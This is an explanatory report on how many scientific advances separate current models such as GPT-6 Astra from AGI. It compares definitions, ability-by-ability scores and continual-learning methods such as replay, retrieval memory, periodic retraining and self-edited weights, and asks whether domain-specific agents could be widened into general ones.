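# How many scientific advances separate current AI from AGI, and whether domain-specific agents could be widened into general ones

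## What counts as AGI, a breakthrough and a domain-specific agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive abilities, rather than one that does well at a single job such as translation or chess. The aim goes back to the 1950s. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, the term became common in the early 2000s, when researchers wanted to distinguish this aim from the applied work that then dominated the field. Since September 2026, some senior figures in the industry have suggested that AGI already exists.

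The first of two linked questions is how many scientific advances, and of what size, separate today's systems from AGI or from something beyond it. For example, a current model stops learning when its training ends, so an assistant that has helped an accounts office for a month has gained no lasting skill. Researchers disagree about whether fixing this requires one new idea, several, or only sustained engineering.

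The other question is whether agents built for one domain, which are growing in number, could become general with little extra work. For example, a coding agent already reads files, runs programs and corrects its own errors. Could it also prepare a tax return if someone gave it the forms?

### How developers build a current system

Most leading systems begin with pretraining. Developers train a transformer, a type of neural network that relates each part of its input to the other parts, to predict the next fragment of text across a very large amount of writing and code. After each wrong prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Because the data cover many subjects, including law, chemistry and cookery, the result is a general model that people can apply to many kinds of task. At this stage it is better at continuing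 a document than at following an instruction.

Fine-tuning turns the raw model into a usable assistant by training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers can also fine-tune a model for one field, for instance on court judgments.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task whose success a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. If five of 64 attempts at a problem succeed, training shifts the weights to make attempts like those five more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, but somebody has to supply the checking program, and none exists for much ordinary work, such as judging whether a negotiation went well. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI credits its flagship model,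 GPT-6 Astra, to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to act in line with human goals).

The last layer is ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that surrounds the finished model and determines what information it receives and what actions it can take. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists its usual parts as prompt assembly, tool access, memory management and error recovery. In a typical loop, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, the model replies with a request to use one, and the scaffold runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the scaffold stops it. A model in such a loop is an AI agent, which can complete several steps without a person's input at each one.

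The scaffold, meaning the software around a model, can change results a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that drops an agent into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the same Astra model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. This makes missing advances harder to count, since a failure may lie in the model or in the scaffold. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, doubts that better scaffolds alone would close the gap. She argued in early 2026 that agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and that this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects.

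### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must handle many kinds of paid work without step-by-step direction. It doesn't need any particular mental faculty, so a machine with no lasting memory would qualify if it could still do the work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

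*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, whom it must at least match in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test scores. The ten abilities, which include reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10 per cent of a total score, and 100 per cent means AGI. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

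Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets the most demanding standard for AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he defined it as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", and stressed the word "all" (transcribed in Marcus, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). He included inventing a theory on the scale of general relativity, creating a new genre of art, and the physical intelligence that athletes show. He has since proposed testing whether an AI with only the knowledge available up to 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905 (Exame, *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos*, 2026).

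These definitions can't be ranked so that a system meeting one also meets all the less demanding ones. A system could score 100 per cent on the list of Hendrycks and colleagues and still lack the trade knowledge needed for most paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. They compare a machine with one educated adult, and expressly not with the pooled skills of all such adults, whereas Hassabis compares it with the best that anyone has achieved in any field, a standard that no individual human meets. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, co-wrote the Hendrycks paper and also says he shares Hassabis's definition, which suggests that the two are easily confused.

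Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for its launch on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, tied the claim to the Charter's definition. Astra arguably meets that definition, since it can fill in forms, update records, build websites and troubleshoot software largely on its own. It fails Hassabis's definition, however inventive it is, because it works through a computer and has no physical skills. In an interview for Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, published after Astra's release, Hassabis still placed AGI two to three years away.

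It is doubtful that OpenAI's Astra passes as AGI. It completed 41.4 per cent of AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, and OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted from The New Stack in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said outright that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Both also lead companies that gain commercially if people believe them, which does not make the claim false but is a reason to want the threshold stated first.

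People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether a model meets it. The commentator Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, met OpenAI's definition. Cotra applied the same definition and disagreed, pointing out, for example, that the model could not manage a profitable vending machine. The words "most" and "outperform" in the definition leave much open, including which people to compare the machine against and how much help it may have.

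Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined this problem more systematically. He used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on human mental testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and under economic definitions it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates the problem rather than measuring it. It still bears on Brockman's claim, because the Charter's definition is close to the economic ones and benchmark scores are not evidence about labour.

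Narrowing the definition helps only partly. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, limited AGI to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and dealings with other people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), he judged that Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, "almost" met even this definition. He calls it "jagged" AGI because it is well ahead of people in some parts of a task and well behind in others.

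Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a stage beyond AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A fuller definition describes ASI as a system, or a group of systems, far beyond the best people or large expert organisations in nearly every field. Including organisations matters because a research institute already outdoes any one of its members, so a machine that equalled its best scientist would not yet outdo the institute. The distance from AGI to ASI also depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis thinks of AGI roughly as a single system with the talents of Einstein and Mozart, which would already surpass every individual person in breadth.

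### Three sizes of advance

An advance, in the broadest sense, is any research result that removes an obstacle to AGI. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorts advances by size and examines what it would take to close the gaps identified in *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja co-wrote.

The smallest kind of advance is "business-as-usual" research and engineering, in which teams improve a system step by step with methods they already have, for example by giving a voice model better-labelled audio data. A standard breakthrough is an advance on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and which work through a problem at length before they answer. The largest is a paradigm shift, which reshapes the field, as the pretrained transformer did. It let teams build a translator and a summariser from the same model, when previously they would commonly have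 trained a separate model for each.

Khoja and Hiscott conclude that routine work will probably close every gap on the ten-ability list except continual learning, which is the ability to learn from new experience after deployment and retain what was learned without losing old skills. They expect continual learning to require one standard breakthrough, but probably not a paradigm shift.

That number applies only to their definition of AGI. The count is already zero if Brockman's reading of the present is right. Hassabis's definition also requires AI to produce original theories and capable robots, which may take routine work or a good deal more. So experts who disagree on whether AGI needs one breakthrough or several may hold the same view of the technology.

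Another weakness of the scale is that it defines each of the larger sizes by a single example and gives no way to measure them. Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, so the reasoning models could be classed as routine engineering, the persistent application of a known method. But they improved what models could do so much that Khoja and Hiscott use them as their standard example of a breakthrough. A method's novelty and the size of its effect don't always match, and both are easier to judge afterwards than in advance.

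### Three ways to be domain-specific

A domain-specific agent is an AI system that acts with some autonomy and is built or sold for one field, such as coding or law. The term covers quite different systems, depending on which part is specialised.

An agent's restriction to one domain may come from its architecture and training data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took board positions as input and produced moves. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Neither system can take a legal contract as input or comment on it. Such purpose-built systems can be superb in their domain, but they cannot apply their skill outside it.

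Specialisation by fine-tuning leaves much more of the general model intact. Further training on court judgments changes the model's weights, but it still takes in and produces text, so a user can still ask it about chemistry. How well it answers depends on how much of its earlier ability survived the extra training.

The lightest form changes only the scaffold and its permissions, leaving the general model's weights as they were. For example, a company might instruct a general model to discuss only billing and connect it only to the billing database. This layer can be worth a lot of money. Entrepreneur cites SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool, as a sign that competition is moving from the model to the software around it. Many products combine the two lighter forms by putting a fine-tuned model inside a restrictive scaffold.

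Under an older definition, a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to a different domain without redesigning it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was the standard case, since no number of demonstrations would have taught it to sort mail. A person, by contrast, can move from cooking to driving to minding children with some teaching. The definition fits AlphaGo well but fits a large share of today's agents badly, because the model inside them changes domain whenever someone changes the prompt. Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked for a games console; it worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games. When told to launch a business, the same model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to fill the first issues.

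By the older standard, a billing agent that runs on such a model is a general system under restriction. Engineers would have to build a different system to widen AlphaGo, but they could widen the billing agent by rewriting its instructions and giving it new tools. The agent could then do the new work about as well as the underlying model allows.

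## Scoring today's models against a list of human abilities

An agent is limited by its underlying model, so it matters which human abilities current models still lack. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this gap with their ten-ability score. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent.

### How the score works

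Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges mental abilities in three levels. The top level is a general factor, which psychologists call g. It reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. The second level consists of broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the third consists of dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering a short list of digits. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each broad ability's ten points among narrow abilities that a grader can test.

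Mathematics, for example, has five branches worth two points each, with one point for rudimentary skill and both for proficiency. A model earns both arithmetic points if it correctly answers more than 95 per cent of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and has not memorised the answers. The test for induction is Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. A model takes the puzzles once as images and once as verbal descriptions. Each time, it earns one point for scoring above the human median or two for reaching the 90th percentile, so induction is worth four points.

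The tests of long-term memory storage have stricter conditions. In one, the model reads a new 3,000-word story, goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, and then answers questions about the plot in a fresh session without external tools. Without the fresh session, the model could look back at the story in its context window, the text it can process at once.

The grader then adds up the points. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict performance on other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this holds for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than hearing.

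| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to changed rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | False answers, some fluency tests |
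| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, part of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, mouse control |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The total is less exact than the table suggests. The framework lists tasks without specifying which tests to use, so two graders can choose different tests and reach different totals. It also awards points in coarse steps. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, so a model that scored 79 per cent on all five would get zero, the same as a model that could not see. Most people could not get full marks, which require a score at the 90th percentile on the Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every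 area tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Marcus helped write the definition, but when he disputed Huang's claim in September that AGI had arrived, he relied instead on ten requirements he had named in a bet, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the research and consulting firm Forrester.

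Individual results give some idea of how GPT-6 Astra would do. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it stops working. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games on which Astra did so well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once frontier models figure out how a game works, they generally need about as many moves as people do. But one of the most publicised results of the year might raise Astra's total by only one percentage point, which is all that adaptation is worth. Astra would probably still get zero for long-term storage because, as Forrester points out, it lost whatever it had learned in a session when the run ended.

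### The remaining gaps, ability by ability

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of full marks. Working memory, vision and hearing together account for 16 of these, long-term storage for 10, speed for 7, retrieval for 6, reasoning for 3 and general knowledge for 1. Khoja and Hiscott estimated the size of the missing advances for every gap except general knowledge. Hendrycks contributed to their essay, so it is not an independent check on the framework.

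They expect routine work to be enough in vision, and for spatial reasoning they have a trend to support this. On part of SPACE, a benchmark developed by Apple, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 scored 43.8 per cent. GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8 per cent in internal tests at the Center for AI Safety. People average 88.9 per cent, and the pass mark is 80. If progress had continued at the same pace, models would have passed by early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro has already passed another of the five visual reasoning tests, a chart-reading benchmark called CharXiv. It scored 81.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 69.5, according to Google's own figures from late 2025, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces.

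Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether a model can tell if the events in short videos are physically plausible. The best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than guessing, and the pass mark is 85 per cent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that machines may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves. Khoja and Hiscott reply that general progress tends to raise results on many tests at once, which may be right, but they had no upward trend to cite in this case.

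The gap in reasoning may be a gap in vision. Leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on the Raven's puzzles when given a verbal description instead of the images, and with the description they beat most people. An engineer also found that enlarging a visual logic puzzle, without changing its logic, sharply reduced models' performance, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Both results suggest that models can find the rule but have trouble seeing the pattern, so better perception could close most of the gap without a new method of reasoning.

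Results on working memory are similarly split. GPT-5 has full marks for text, and all the points it lost were for sounds, images and combinations of the two. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 59.7. Khoja and Hiscott again expect routine work to be enough, but the pass mark is 90, and at that rate of improvement models would not reach it until about mid-2027.

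In hearing, GPT-5 transcribes speech as well as people do, even with background noise, but it lost points on distinguishing speech sounds, following a rhythm and judging music. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the large companies have simply given audio a low priority, noting that Sesame AI, a start-up that makes voice companions, had better voice models than any of theirs. If they are right, better-labelled recordings and shorter delays would fill much of the gap.

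GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored three for speed. The models read, write and calculate faster than people but are slower at many tasks involving images, sound or operating a computer. GPT-5 also sometimes reasons at length about a simple request, and that time counts against it in the framework. Khoja and Hiscott class improving speed as routine work too, because the cost and time needed for a given level of performance have been falling every year.

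Hallucination, the confident statement of false information, accounts for four of the six points that GPT-5 lost on retrieval. OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark asks specific factual questions that the model must answer without searching the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 per cent of them, while the pass mark is below 5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less, which Khoja and Hiscott take as evidence that known methods can solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 72.1 per cent on a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, against 34.9 for GPT-5.1. These scores show a large difference in knowledge, but not how often either model gave a false answer instead of declining to answer. The pass mark counts only false answers, so a model could meet it by declining almost every question.

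Long-term memory storage is the exception. Khoja and Hiscott treat it as the same problem as continual learning, the only one they expect to require a standard breakthrough. Developers can partly compensate for the lack of long-term memory by putting more text into the context window, but this becomes impractical over weeks or months, and the model starts afresh with each session. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that the solution might be to make lasting changes to the model's weights.

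Khoja estimates a 50 per cent chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. These odds depend heavily on continual learning. A model with full marks on everything except storage would score 90 per cent, so it would need more than half the storage points to pass 95. Khoja is in effect confident that the one breakthrough on the list will arrive within about five years, although he and Hiscott call this gap the most uncertain of all. The trends on SPACE and MindCube provide little evidence about this gap.

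### Whether an average is the right summary

The total is an average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term storage would score 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI, yet it could not remember yesterday's instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of almost the same example, which they describe as a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

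Fourati wants to replace the average itself. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The system in the example would score zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati justifies this kind of penalty on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another. For instance, poor working memory limits how well a person can reason.

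The geometric mean belongs to a family of averages with the formula

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The ordinary average has p = 1, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the whole range. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24. His starting average for GPT-5 is 58 per cent, one point higher than the published total, but the difference is too small to matter here.

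Fourati's results depend on the floor he substitutes for zero scores. He uses one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent instead of zero, but a floor of one hundredth would give it about 39 per cent. Even without a floor, small improvements near zero can raise the score a lot. In the example with nine perfect scores, raising storage from 0 to 1 per cent lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63 per cent, although a system that remembers one thing in a hundred is scarcely more useful than one that remembers nothing.

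Fourati also notes that his 24 per cent is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where different versions scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, and there is no reason why its percentages should match a measure of general intelligence. When Fourati applied his formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent, partly because none of them tested long-term memory. He acknowledges that such a score is only as informative as the tests used to calculate it.

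A stricter formula can also penalise a single missing ability too heavily. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine abilities would also have an average of 90 and a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would say this person lacked general intelligence. Losing the ability to form memories is far more disabling, because much other learning depends on it. Neither formula captures this difference, since both treat the ten abilities as interchangeable. Fourati is right that 57 per cent makes GPT-5 look closer to AGI than it was, but his 24 per cent is not a better estimate of the remaining distance. The separate scores are more useful for counting advances, because they show which gaps remain.

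### Whether closing one gap helps to close the others

The count of one breakthrough also depends on the list of abilities being complete. The LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* objects that language models lack something hard to name that most people have. Its example is a hairdresser who cuts a client's hair exactly as requested and then remarks that it looks awful. GPT-5 gets full marks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, so the score would not reveal such a weakness. But until somebody identifies the missing quality, nobody can test for it or estimate how much work it would take to add.

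In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) gives a much longer list, with twenty-three constraints on general intelligence in eight groups. He draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One constraint is symbol grounding, which requires a system's words to connect to things in the world and not only to other words. An AI researcher might ask whether a model's internal symbols have this connection. A lawyer would point out that someone whose words lacked it could not serve as a witness or make a contract.

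Bakshi began with thirty candidate constraints. He kept those that any general intelligence would need, that did not follow from another item on the list, that operated at a distinct level of description, and that had support from at least two fields. He argues that the remaining constraints cannot be reduced to one another, in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or database entries, so no law of physics picks out everything that counts as money. Bakshi concludes that progress on one constraint is not, by itself, progress on the others, and that no single architectural advance can produce AGI.

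This conclusion doesn't follow as directly as he suggests, because distinct properties can respond to the same cause. Neither height nor weight can be reduced to the other, but a better diet can increase both. Similarly, one training method could help a model with several constraints, even if no theory could reduce them to a single problem. Experiments would have to show whether this happens. Bakshi offers five testable predictions, and he expects some constraints to turn out to be reducible, or solvable with methods already in development. He examines only six in depth and presents the other seventeen as candidates for further study, so his list is not a count of twenty-three missing breakthroughs.

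There is evidence that gaps in a model often shrink together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities closely track the amount of computing used in pretraining. Similarly, seven of the ten ability scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better perception alone could raise a model's scores for vision, working memory and reasoning. But some of GPT-5's gains had separate causes. GPT-4, as tested, could not process images or sound, so part of the improvement came from OpenAI adding those inputs.

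The other three scores, for speed, retrieval and storage, did not change. Speed and retrieval may not be hard to improve, given the falling cost of computing and the lower hallucination rates of the Claude models. Storage is harder to improve, because better reasoning or vision does not enable a model with fixed weights to learn from its work.

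## Continual learning, the advance most often said to be missing

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so what it learns during a session lasts only as long as its context. If a user explains an office's filing rules in the morning, the model can follow them all afternoon, but someone has to supply them again in the next session.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, finds it strange that continual learning needs a name. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that nobody would have talked about "continual" learning before the current boom, because all learning was continual.

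*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, describes this kind of learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is what the scaffold stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. New experience is e, and U is the rule that turns experience into a lasting change. In most current agents, only s changes. The proposed remedies differ mainly in which of θ and s they change, and how often.

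### Catastrophic forgetting

A model could learn on the job if developers kept training it on whatever it encountered there, but new training can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of old abilities. Researchers demonstrated this problem in neural networks in 1989.

A model with only two weights can show how learning a new task disrupts an old one. Suppose it predicts whether an invoice needs a manager's approval by adding one weight if the supplier is overseas and another if the amount is above £10,000. A total of 1 means yes, 0 means no, and both weights start at 0. The first task consists of large overseas invoices, which all need approval. Training raises both weights equally until each reaches 0.5, for a total of 1. The second task consists of small overseas invoices, which never need approval. Only the overseas weight applies to them, so training lowers it to 0. The model now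 classifies small overseas invoices correctly, but gives large ones a total of 0.5, halfway between yes and no.

The two tasks did not conflict, because an overseas weight of 0 and an amount weight of 1 would have handled both. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of invoice would have found those values. But the second batch contained no large invoices, so training on it could not raise the amount weight. A language model has billions of weights, and many contribute to several skills, so new training can damage seemingly unrelated abilities.

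Around 2016 and 2017, researchers developed several defences against forgetting. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. Distillation trains the updated network to keep giving the old network's answers, and expansion adds new weights for the new task. All of these methods have drawbacks. For example, replay needs the old data and takes more computing as that data accumulates, and a strong regularisation penalty leaves the network less able to learn anything new.

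Researchers call this last problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, combines stability and plasticity in one score. Plasticity is the average success rate on each task just after the agent has worked on it, stability is one minus the average amount forgotten, and the score is their harmonic mean. An agent with a plasticity of 90 per cent and a stability of 50 per cent would score 64 per cent, so learning new tasks well cannot fully make up for forgetting old ones.

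### Learning outside the weights

The simplest way to avoid overwriting the weights is to leave them unchanged and store experience as text. The scaffold can keep the whole history in the context window, or the model can write notes as it works and read them later. An early example, *CLIN* (2023), was an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that kept a written memory of its attempts at tasks such as growing a plant in a virtual science world. On repeated attempts, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes in writing, by 23 percentage points. The memory also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

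A full history becomes slower and more expensive to process as it grows, and eventually it no longer fits in the model's context window. Notes are shorter, but the model has to predict what will matter later, and whatever it leaves out is lost. Some knowledge may also be hard to write down. A person can have excellent notes on Portuguese grammar and still not speak Portuguese. It is unclear how much of an experienced employee's skill is similarly hard to capture in notes.

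Retrieval memory keeps the context short by storing experiences in an external database and adding only the relevant ones to the context. Mem0, a widely used system, extracts memories at each step and later searches for those closest to the current situation. Nothing overwrites the old entries, but the system can still in effect forget them, because the search can miss the entry that matters or return one that is out of date.

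An agent can also revise its scaffold more broadly, including its instructions and procedures. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on four text tasks in sequence. The version tuned for learning new tasks finished with an average score of 76.1 per cent and had forgotten only 0.4 per cent. A version tuned for retention forgot slightly less, 0.27 per cent, but averaged 70.7 per cent. The trade-off between learning and retention remained, though it was far smaller than in the invoice example. With only four tasks, the test doesn't show whether forgetting would stay this low over a longer sequence.

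In longer sequences, one improvement may break an earlier one. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, examined programs that automatically improve an agent and found that their gains built on each other only when the process included a check for such breakage. Without the check, the programs tended towards shortcuts that did not generalise. This is a technical report from a company, RELAI, but the finding is plausible, since software engineers rerun old tests after every change to catch the same problem.

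### Changing the weights

Developers can also update a model's weights periodically by fine-tuning it on new material. The model is out of date between rounds, and each round may make it forget some of what it learned earlier. Inc. Russia describes one such method, Synapse, from the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including elections and typhoons, so that no model could already know the answers. A second language model turned these events into training data made up of news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. After training with Synapse, Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 73.7 per cent of questions correctly, against 63.3 per cent with one of the best alternative methods. Google's Gemma 3 scored 79.1 per cent, against 53.7 per cent.

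Synapse was weaker on exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, where looking up the answer in a database still worked better. The researchers suggest combining the two. They have not yet run the method continuously on real news, where updates would have to accumulate without damaging each other.

Businesses already pay for periodic retraining. Trajectory, a start-up profiled by Inc. Russia, connects an open model to a customer's applications, gathers feedback on the model's work and retrains it automatically. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, uses the service to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Investors valued Trajectory at $300 million, which is evidence of demand but not of how well the models retain what they learn.

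A more ambitious approach is to change the weights while the model is in use. In test-time training, the system builds a small training exercise from its current input and trains on it. If it discards the changes afterwards, it keeps nothing it learned from that input. In SEAL, a 2025 method, a model writes its own training data and then trains on it.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further and let a model edit its weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), they gave an open model with 27 billion weights a programming workspace and a set of practice maths problems with graded answers, and switched off the usual training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised the model's accuracy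 on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

The experiment shows that a model can improve itself this way, but this is not yet continual learning. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The harder problem is to make many edits in sequence without undoing earlier ones. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

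Other researchers want to change the architecture so that some parts of a model learn quickly and others slowly. Google's Titans design includes a memory module that keeps learning as the model reads, and its Nested Learning approach updates different parts of a model at different rates. Google researchers have also proposed giving models a form of sleep, according to DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term memory. At intervals it stops taking input and transfers that information into small modules added to the network, leaving the existing weights unchanged. It then trains on data it has generated itself, a stage the researchers call dreaming. This is a version of expansion, and it is unclear how well it would work after hundreds of sleep cycles, when the model would have many added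 modules to choose between.

Sutton proposes the most radical change, which is to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to do this. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

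Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his research group. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. The continual version also keeps resetting a small share of the network's least useful units, so that some are always free to learn something new. This directly addresses the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting. Fresh units may reduce the need to overwrite old ones, which is a reason to expect less forgetting, but this doesn't show that forgetting can be cured, especially in a network with a trillion parameters.

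### Measuring whether agents learn

An agent can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything, simply because its underlying model was already good at them. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tried to separate the two by running each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They define the gain from experience as

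gain = (R₁ − R₀) / (R_max − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward with experience, R₀ the average without it, and R_max the highest average possible. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has captured 15 of the 60 available points, a gain of 25 per cent.

The benchmark covers six domains, including software engineering, poker and disease forecasting. Each contains a hidden regularity that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In one domain, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may use up to 15 exploratory queries on each question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. Table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries over time. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats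 columns, so the agent also has to discard some of what it has learned.

| Form of memory | Model | Gain (%) | Cost of a run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code, which condenses older history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
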